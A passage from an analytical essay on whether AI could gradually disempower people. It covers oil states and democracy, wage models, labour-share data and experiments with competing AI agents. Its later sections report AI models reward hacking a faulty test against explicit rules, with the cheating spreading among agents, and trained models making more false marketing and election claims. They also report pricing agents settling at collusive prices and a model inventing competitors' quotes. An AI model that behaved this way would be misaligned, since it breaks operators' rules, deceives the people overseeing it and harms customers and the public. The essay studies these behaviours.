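He also objects to the assumption that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection, the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and public discussion of it, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. If countries diverge, people would have to lose influence permanently in each one separately. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries compete, and those that hold back will fall behind.

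Jedlička's reconstruction is only partly fair. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots and wars, although they break out after the decisive cyberattack. *Gradual Disempowerment* also allows for resistance, but gives reasons why it would become less effective, such as strikes that no longer reduce output and police who no longer need to be persuaded. Jedlička acknowledges the paper's prediction that AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution, but he doesn't show that it is wrong.

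He is more convincing about timing. Those reasons apply only once machines have replaced most workers and police. Before then, when people would be losing their jobs, employers still need staff and governments still need officers. Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why nobody uses the leverage this gives workers and police while it lasts. They suggest that the early losses might be comfortable or hard to see. That is plausible when an office quietly stops hiring beginners, but less plausible for mass unemployment.

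Resistance is difficult to forecast. Jedlička refers to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds. To illustrate, suppose each of 100 clerks will refuse to use an AI system once enough colleagues have refused. One clerk will refuse alone, one needs a single colleague to have refused first, one needs two, and so on up to 99. Each refusal triggers the next until all 100 have refused. But if the clerk who needed one colleague needs two instead, only the first clerk refuses. A survey would find almost no difference between the two groups. So a quiet public may still come to resist, and public anger isn't good evidence that resistance will succeed.

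Several of Jedlička's mechanisms could also contribute to gradual disempowerment. He describes how early choices can become locked in, as Britain's railway gauge did, and how people may become attached to AI companions from childhood. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry and who defend its expansion. If that bloc won, it would be the political force that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Jedlička doesn't specify when one mechanism would prevail over another. He grants that the gradual scenarios could play out for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order.

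The critique adds possible futures but does little to show which one is likely. Narayanan told his audience that there was already a political backlash against AI, but a backlash can produce good rules, bad rules or none.

### AI as a mediator

The second argument is that AI could improve collective decision-making. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group in the United Kingdom wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and showed the group the leading statements. Members criticised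 the statement the group preferred, and the system revised it.

The experiments involved 5,734 participants. Participants preferred the system's statements to those written by a human mediator 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. The mediators were other participants, not professional facilitators, so the system modestly outperformed a fairly weak baseline. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process, equivalent to roughly four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly split question. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample produced similar results.

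Tessler and colleagues found that the successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority, which suggests the system didn't simply write up the majority's opinion. But participants never spoke to one another, and the system didn't check facts. It used a language model from 2022, so its performance is a poor guide to what a current system could do.

AI can improve political conversations without bringing people closer to agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for online chats. For some pairs, an AI assistant suggested more polite or more understanding ways to phrase a message before it was sent. The suggestions improved how people felt about the conversation and made them more willing to grant opponents a say, but did not change their views on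 gun policy. Such an assistant would not bring a town closer to a decision about its bypass, but it may make the decision easier for residents to live with.

Deployments can reach far more people than experiments, but they provide weaker evidence. In early 2025, about 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted thousands of ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped to summarise the results. No small planning office could have read and sorted that much material by hand in a few weeks. But the participants chose to take part, and no comparable town did the same exercise without AI, so it's hard to say whether officials learned more than they would have from an ordinary survey.

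In *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2025) consider how AI affects citizens' ability to make informed choices, the running of elections, and the principles underlying democracy. Several of them helped to build the tools just described, yet they give the dangers as much attention as the opportunities. They think AI could help governments learn from citizens and help citizens find common ground, but could also mislead voters or disrupt elections.

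The arguments for adaptation and for AI mediation support each other here. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people who point out a bottleneck often stop there. If clinical trials limit how fast AI can deliver new medicines, they want to ask how to run trials better. A planning office could likewise replace its written consultation by inviting a random sample of residents to discuss the bypass over a few evenings with an AI mediator. It could ask them how much the bypass matters to them as well as whether they want it. This would be like redesigning a factory instead of just replacing its engine. It would require officials who recognise that the old procedure has failed and have the authority to replace it.

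Trials also leave out the influence of customers. Tessler and colleagues designed their system to produce statements that participants would endorse, but in a market, a council with a backlog might pay more for software that clears it, and a social platform might choose whatever keeps people scrolling. OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4o more pleasant when it released an update that made the model flatter users. An honest mediator that tells people their opponents have a point may be hard to sell, even if people are glad of it afterwards.

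Governments could buy or build the tools themselves, though Narayanan and Kapoor warn that doing so too quickly or too slowly carries risks. New York City moved too quickly when it released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. When governments move too slowly, people turn to companies, which are less accountable to the public than agencies are. People already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare because governments offer few chatbots of their own. The same could happen with deliberation if public bodies wait for private platforms to provide it.

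## Do states and economies serve people only while they need them?

Reforming an institution takes people who have both the power to change it and a reason to. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove the reason, because they think institutions serve people largely because they need them. No historical case tests this directly, but some governments have lived on oil and needed little tax from their citizens, while others have suddenly needed millions of soldiers. If need matters as much as Kulveit and colleagues think, political rights should have grown less under the governments that lived on oil and more under those that raised mass armies.

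### Oil and democracy

A rentier state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil makes states less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He rated each country's government from 0 to 10 and measured oil as fuel exports in percent of GDP. Leaving out his controls for religion, OECD membership and the calendar year, and a similar term for other minerals, his main equation is

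score = 0.253 × score five years earlier − 0.0346 × oil + 0.922 × log(income per person)

with oil and income also taken from five years earlier. An exporter as dependent as Kuwait, whose fuel exports equalled about 46% of GDP, loses roughly 1.5 points.

New oil also makes a country richer, which the equation associates with more democracy. Ross imagines a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720 that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. Its economy grows from $34.4 billion to $44.4 billion, of which oil exports are 22.5%. The oil term subtracts 0.78 points and the higher income adds back 0.24, for a net loss of about 0.54 points. The same discovery would mean a loss of 0.93 points for a country with an average income of $800, but only 0.16 points for one with an average income of $8,000.

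Ross also tested possible explanations for oil's effect. One is that people who pay little tax may demand less say in government. When he controlled for the share of revenue that came from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Public spending, which can reduce discontent, accounted for about 7% of the effect, and military spending for about 6%. These figures can't simply be added together because the samples differ, but most of oil's apparent effect remained unexplained. The tax effect was also brief, and disappeared when Ross allowed two or three years for it to work.

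Ross reports a more serious weakness in a footnote to the article. Kuwait and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and one remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. When he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their challenge on comparisons of this kind, with data going back to 1800. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or minerals, eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, 19 tended to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Their statistical models, covering up to 163 countries, showed no resource curse either.

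Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data, that a country's own past is a poor comparison when the whole world is changing. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much faster. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often. If only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person a year count as producers, the others did so five times as often.

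Andersen and Ross attribute the timing to a change in who received the oil profits. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry or forced companies to accept worse terms, mostly in the 1970s. They cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. When they allowed the effect of oil to change in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. Moving the change to 1984 raised the figure to 4.7 points. They tried many dates and 1984 fitted best, so 4.7 is probably near the top of the plausible range.

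Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled earlier studies and found a negative association that was more than trivial but varied a lot between regions. O’Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect. On balance, oil money seems to have helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980, though it explains only a small part of why some countries are democracies. Andersen and Ross estimate that it explains about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers after 1984.

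If this account of the timing is right, it limits the analogy with AI. Oil freed governments from relying on their citizens once the profits reached the treasury. A government that hosts large AI companies could be in that position, but one that buys its AI from abroad would lose wage taxes without gaining a windfall, so it might need its remaining taxpayers more than before.

### Norway and Alaska

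Norway is hard to explain if states serve people only out of need. It found oil in the North Sea in 1969 and has remained among the most democratic countries in the world. Its institutions may have protected it. Norway adopted a constitution in 1814 and gave all adults the vote by 1913, so when the oil money arrived, there were already parties, courts and voters who could insist on sharing it.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, provide some support for this explanation. They compared each of 12 countries that had an oil shock with a weighted mix of countries that had none but had looked similar beforehand. Most of the oil countries ended up less democratic in the long run, but those that had been highly democratic to begin with did not. Similarly, Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a resource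 curse when they left earlier pro-democratic institutions out of the analysis. Masi et al. (2024) found that resource income weakens a state's ability to raise taxes, except where institutions constrain the executive. Andersen and Ross also accept that oil has no average effect on existing democracies. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, trace through several earlier studies the view that resource wealth stabilises whatever kind of government is already in place.

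It's hard to separate Norway's institutions from its wealth, though. Ross found little effect in rich countries, but this is partly because his equation measures oil as a share of the economy, and the same oil field is a smaller share of a bigger economy. Guyana is a useful case because it was much poorer than Norway when its oil boom began. Swenson and Schmoll argue that the boom hasn't transformed Guyana's politics in the way the resource curse predicts, but the boom is still recent.

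Norway also never depended on oil nearly as much as Kuwait did. Its fuel exports were about 13% of GDP in 1995, and Ross's equation subtracts less than half a point for that. The state kept taxing wages, and most Norwegians kept working in jobs unrelated to oil.

Alaska comes closer to a government that pays its people instead of taxing them. Oil supplied most of the state's general revenue for decades. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund that voters added to the state constitution in 1976. Alaskans have kept their vote and their courts, but the dividend has been less secure. After oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half the money for it in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that the legislature could set the amount annually, regardless of the formula in the statute. Alaska also has advantages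 that a country may lack. Federal law protects its residents' rights, and residents who dislike how the state treats them can move to another state.

Established democracies can apparently survive a large fall in their need for taxes, at least while they still need people for nearly everything else. The oil evidence is more worrying for people living under autocracies. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it could keep them from ever gaining the rights that Norwegians had before 1969.

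### Soldiers, taxpayers and voters

Wartime extensions of the vote give some support to Duvenaud's claim that states extended political power because they needed people. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. Taxes could have a similar effect. Ross cites historians who trace demands for representation in early modern England and France to rulers' attempts to raise money. He also cites a study of Jordan in the 1980s, where a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad increased the pressure for representation.

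There are plenty of counterexamples. Britain widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without conscripting anyone, and New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 though the state wasn't asking them to fight. Prussia conscripted men from 1814, but until 1918 it sorted voters into three classes by how much tax they paid, and each class chose the same number of electors, so a few rich men could have as much say as most of the men in the army. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little sign that taxation led to democracy in the Middle East, where heavy taxes caused revolts that didn't turn into demands for representation.

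A big army can also help a ruler stay in power. In Ross's data for 105 countries between 1985 and 1995, countries with more of their labour force in the military tended to be less democratic. This suggests that being needed gives people something to bargain with, but that whether they get anything for it depends on how well they can organise and on what rulers fear. It doesn't refute the claim about wars, because a country may keep many soldiers without calling up new ones and having to bargain with them.

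Rights can also outlast the need that helped to create them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. This counts against the claim that states serve people only while they need them. It is weaker evidence about mass automation, because the men who no longer had to fight still worked and paid taxes.

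### How wages can rise and then collapse

Whether economies will stop needing people's work is a separate question. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat all work as small tasks that require different amounts of computing. In their model, machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so a lot of one can't easily make up for too little of another.

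At first, automation makes workers more valuable, because machines take over the easy tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which are now the bottleneck. But as the remaining tasks become fewer, there are eventually enough workers to do them all, and labor is no longer the bottleneck. From then on, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Let *s* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. If the tasks are fairly strong complements (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the model gives

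output = 1 ÷ [ *s*² ÷ *K* + (1 − *s*)² ÷ *L* ]

wage = output² × (1 − *s*)² ÷ *L*²

until *s* reaches *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*). With four units of capital and one of labour, which are invented amounts, that point comes at 80%.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% |
| 50% | 3.20 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
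| 80% or more | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

Wages rise by about 70% and then fall below where they started, reaching their lowest point while people are still needed for a fifth of all tasks. More capital can reverse the fall. If capital grew from four units to nine while automation stayed at 80%, the wage would recover to 3.24, because workers would be the bottleneck again. After full automation, extra capital no longer raises the wage, which stays at 1.

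Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines and automation advances at a steady pace, wages rise forever. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows about ten times faster than in the first case, but wages collapse. In the fourth future, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover once capital catches up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that policy has to be adaptive, since nobody knows which future is coming.

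A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also help workers, but it would reduce output by a growing amount. Both are political decisions, so people would need to keep enough influence to make them.

In this model, labour's share of output is a better warning sign than wages. In the example, it falls from the start, even while wages are still rising, so rising wages are not good evidence that people's position is safe.

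### Labour's share and jobs in 2026

Labour's share is now falling in the United States. It was 52.7% of non-farm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a broader Commerce Department measure, in which pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

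These figures are hard to reconcile with *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes labour's share of American GDP as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. Different measures give different levels, but the Bureau's series has not been stable. Scheid (2026) reported for S&P Global that it averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and 55.5% from the start of 2020 to the middle of 2026. So most of the fall came before generative AI, and GDN Online mentions weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. AI may have contributed to the latest part, but we can't tell how much from the share alone.

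Workers haven't become poorer on average. According to the Bureau's figures, hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose 2.4% and profits per unit of output at non-financial companies rose 18.7%. We would expect this pattern in the early stages of relative disempowerment, but also in any good year for profits.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After adjusting for other changes at each firm, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers kept their jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to replace work than to assist with it, and employers cut jobs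 rather than pay.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Fairlie and Wu looked for a similar effect in government survey data for June through August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure hadn't risen significantly either. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment.

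These findings don't necessarily conflict. A relative fall of 16% could mean that exposed jobs shrank by 8% while other jobs grew by 9.5%. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in programming without adding to unemployment. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring, which fits Drago and Laine's forecast that firms would start by hiring fewer beginners. But slower hiring has many other causes.

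None of these studies measures political influence. Labour's share has dropped almost ten points below its 1980s average, so researchers could in principle check whether governments became less responsive to workers as it fell. It would be hard to separate the effect of that fall from other changes in American politics since then.

### A state that can afford to pay

An invented example shows how a collapse in labour's share would affect the public finances. Output doubles while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, and the state taxes wages and profits alike at 30%.

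| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 |
| Part of revenue that comes from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Wages after tax | 42 | 14 |
| Profits after tax | 28 | 126 |

Workers have lost 28. The state can pay them that amount and still have 32 left for everything else, up from 30. Nobody has to end up worse off, and owners of capital still have more than four times what they had before.

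The state no longer has a financial reason to make the payment. Workers used to bring in 18, which was most of the budget, but they now bring in 6 and cost 28, a net expense of 22. A government that wanted only to maximise its spare revenue would have protected them before and would drop them now. A government that answers to voters may still pay, as Norway and Alaska did, but only because of votes, laws or a sense of obligation. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this shift of burdens.

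The state also has less slack than it seems to. To pay the 28 and keep at least 30, it has to tax profits at about 29%, nearly the full rate. If companies bargained the rate down to 15%, revenue would be 33, and only 5 would remain after the transfer. The owners have 126 that they could spend on campaigning for that lower rate. This is one reason some people want taxes on the use of AI in place before wages fall.

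Compensation wouldn't restore workers' relative position either. After tax, they began with 60% of all income, and they would end with 25% even if fully compensated. If the state gave them all its revenue, leaving nothing for schools or police, they would still have only 74 against the owners' 126.

### Who owns the machines

The table's most important assumption is that workers and owners are different people. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, by contrast, one representative household does all the work and owns all the capital, so wages can collapse without anyone becoming poor. In the earlier example, the household's wage falls from 2.56 to 1.00, but its total income still rises to 5.00. The model was built to study wages and output, so it can't be used to determine who would receive the returns on capital.

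If everyone in the tax example owned an equal share of the capital, people would have a total of 140 after tax instead of 70, with no transfers. If a twentieth of them owned all of it, the rest would depend on the state for most of their income. Davidson expects human owners to keep control, while Drago and Laine fear a permanent aristocracy. They could both be right, because owners can stay in charge while most people own very little.

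*Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that capital ownership or a basic income could let people share in the growth, but still expects them to lose their role in economic decisions. It predicts that AI systems will increasingly choose investments and suppliers, too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise, and that some systems may in effect own themselves. A shareholder would still have some explicit control that someone living on a transfer lacks, because she can sell her shares or vote against the board, as long as the courts enforce those rights.

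The history of oil suggests that property is less secure when its owners cannot vote. In the 1960s and 1970s, as Andersen and Ross describe, almost every oil-exporting country in the developing world seized the assets of foreign oil companies. The companies had contracts, expertise and control of world shipping, but they still lost most of their profits within about a decade. No politician in those countries needed their votes. Capital owned by a whole population would be harder to seize, as long as its owners could vote out a government that tried.

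## Does competition turn well-behaved models to harmful ends?

People who own AI systems will use them to compete for customers, votes and attention. Critch expected competition to push even well-behaved systems towards harm, while Christiano replied that aligned systems could compete just as hard and still serve their owners. Researchers have since run experiments in which AI models compete with one another or work in teams. It matters whether the models in these experiments misbehave, because better alignment could stop a model from lying to customers or breaking its instructions, but it helps less when the model harms other people by doing what its operator asks.

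### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama (8 billion parameters each), to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model read the description of a real product, a candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two competing messages based on it. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on both messages and chose one.

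El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and the researchers discard the other message. Text feedback adds a second task, in which the model learns to predict each audience member's comments. Comments can show which part of a message people liked, which the audience's choice alone doesn't show.

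After the models were trained, GPT-4o checked messages about products, candidates and events that the models hadn't seen before. These are the shares it flagged before training and after text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen | Relative change | Llama | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% → 29.87% | +11.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +8.5% |
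| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% → 7.23% | +26.8% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16.3% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +39.8% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Even the 188.6% rise is only about three more posts per hundred. In one such post, Qwen or Llama gave the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan as 80, when the news article said at least 78. Llama's social media disinformation fell, though it remained more common than Qwen's.

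The figures in the paper's abstract are misleading because some combine results from different models or methods. El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Llama made that sales gain with rejection fine-tuning, which raised its misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from text feedback. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The reported gains in sales and votes are also actually win rates, so a gain of 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one.

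Real people also preferred the trained model's sales text to the untrained model's, in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This was close to the 55.9% that the trained model achieved with simulated customers. El and Zou did not test their campaign messages on real voters.

Most of the trained model's gain in simulation came from pitches that GPT-4o considered acceptable, so the gain doesn't mean that people preferred being misled. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the model's pitches. Even if every one of those won purely by misleading the customer, they would explain at most 2.6 of the 5.9 points it gained. Rejection fine-tuning also made Qwen more misleading without making it more successful, raising its misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% but leaving its win rate at 50.1%. Honest selling therefore seems to lose few sales. A direct test would be to remove the false messages from the training data and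 measure how much of the gain remains, but El and Zou leave this to future work.

The results also depend on how the simulated audience is described. When El and Zou used age, income and similar facts instead of personality, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but on average election disinformation didn't rise and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Qwen and Llama did become somewhat misaligned, because they made more false claims despite instructions to stay truthful. Populism is a less clear case, since a candidate may want a populist speech. The experiment somewhat supports the scenario Davidson raised against his own view, in which customers' preferences lead companies to sell less truthful systems. But it also suggests developers could prevent much of the harm by checking for false claims during training. Whether they would depends on their incentives, since the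 harm falls mostly on the public. OpenAI refused to let El and Zou train GPT-4o-mini on election material, but El and Zou report no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Models can also behave worse without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) varied what models could see of one another's work without changing the models themselves. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task properly. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

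Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat could influence other agents by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing them how to do it, and there is evidence for both. When agents working alone read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team who had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents working alone had no cheat to copy, so the sentence must have worked as a kind of permission. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, which is still very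 high given that the agents knew about the failed audit. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. Since honest code always failed the faulty test, a teammate's cheat may have been the only example of code that passed.

Cheating could also spread between agents. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. It stayed at 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. The effect didn't last, though, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. In a separate experiment without networks, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation. On that problem, the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had earlier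 seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose first record had been empty.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also find cheats on their own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how an agent working on mathematical proofs found a way to fool the checker, and the trick spread through a library that stored every accepted proof.

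These agents broke an explicit rule, so this is model misalignment, even though tests of single agents would mostly have missed it. Their behavior resembles the Hugging Face hack, in which one agent justified carrying on by noting that its peers were doing the same. The agents were teammates, so competition had little to do with it. The operators' system was part of the cause, because it prohibited cheating but accepted results obtained by cheating. Companies create the same problem when they prohibit shortcuts but promote employees who take them.

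Better alignment might be enough to prevent this. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But one model's record is limited evidence. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### High prices without an agreement

Pricing agents can harm customers while following their instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a GPT-4 agent set prices for each of two simulated firms, which sold similar products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profits. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but didn't tell them that the rival was also an AI or that they should avoid undercutting it. The agents couldn't communicate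 with each other.

Each unit costs 1 to make. Two firms that each chose their best price for a single round would charge 1.47 (the competitive price), while a monopolist owning both would charge 1.92 (the monopoly price). The GPT-4 agents typically settled above the competitive price. They averaged about 1.69 with a prompt that mentioned that lower prices sell more. Their prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, when the prompt replaced this with an instruction not to undermine profitability. Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the profitability prompt on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

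The experiment's demand formula shows why high prices can last. If a firm charges *p* and its rival charges *q*, the firm sells

100 × e^(4(2 − *p*)) ÷ [e^(4(2 − *p*)) + e^(4(2 − *q*)) + 1]

units, and earns *p* − 1 on each. This gives the following profits per round, where 1.66 is the most profitable price for a firm whose rival charges 1.92.

| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
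| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |

Firm A gains 7 by undercutting B for one round. If B retaliates with the competitive price and A has to match it, both earn 12 less per round than before, so a single round of retaliation more than cancels A's gain. A patient firm that expects retaliation will keep its price high. The incentives are like those in the game where two firms decide whether to keep human review, except that here cooperation hurts the firms' customers.

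The agents do seem to take price wars into account. Fish and colleagues rewound completed runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average, about 5% of the monopolist's markup, so such reasoning can raise prices, but only slightly. Retaliation was also mild. Under the prompt that produced the highest prices, agents responded to a rival's price cut of 0.10 by lowering their own price by only about 0.01 in the next round. Avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation for the high prices, since the agents also tended to stay close to their own previous price.

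Skilled people behave in a similar way. Fish and colleagues mention research in which managers with stronger cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high and those with weaker skills got into more price wars. AI might therefore help every small shop set prices as a good manager would. Each shop would be better run, but customers would lose the low prices that came from less skilled competition.

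### How fragile is the effect?

Real firms differ from one another more than the firms in these simulations. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much this matters using DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Two sellers that valued future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10% when one pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less information about its rival's prices. Three sellers charged 36% more than the competitive price, but five charged only 3% more. Using models of different sizes hardly lowered prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

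How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets where firms sell identical goods, customers buy from the cheapest firm, and theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full price history and set a price every round could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries and revised their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced agents set up the same way. A regulator who inspected only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

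*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared remedies using a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The problem was milder to begin with. Under the prompt about protecting profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. Warning the agents in their prompt reduced prices but didn't solve the problem. Deducting expected legal damages from their profits worked better, bringing prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller that priced at random lowered them further.

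All of this evidence comes from simulations, because firms have only recently started using language models to set prices. There is some field evidence on older pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that found margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software.

The models in the main pricing experiments earned the long-run profit their operators asked for. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, they were directly aligned but not socially aligned. These experiments are therefore better evidence than El and Zou's or Vaid's that an institution can serve people worse while its AI systems work as intended. They also support Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI may pursue harmful rewards more effectively, at least compared with earlier pricing algorithms, which needed long training to do the same. But they don't show people losing control. The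 extra money goes from customers to the firms' owners, which fits Davidson's and Greenblatt's expectation that some humans will stay in charge.

However, merchants who want to compete fairly could still end up with collusive prices, even after a model has reassured them. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a case much closer to model misalignment. Claude Opus 5, running a simulated business, noted that price-fixing could be illegal but later moved towards similar coordination anyway. It also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers.

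### What competition law covers

American law may be hard to apply to agents that raise prices independently. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said that cases depend on whether competitors made an agreement. Courts dismissed two lawsuits over hotel pricing software mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among the hotels. The two firms in Fish and colleagues' study had no agreement, and their agents exchanged no messages.

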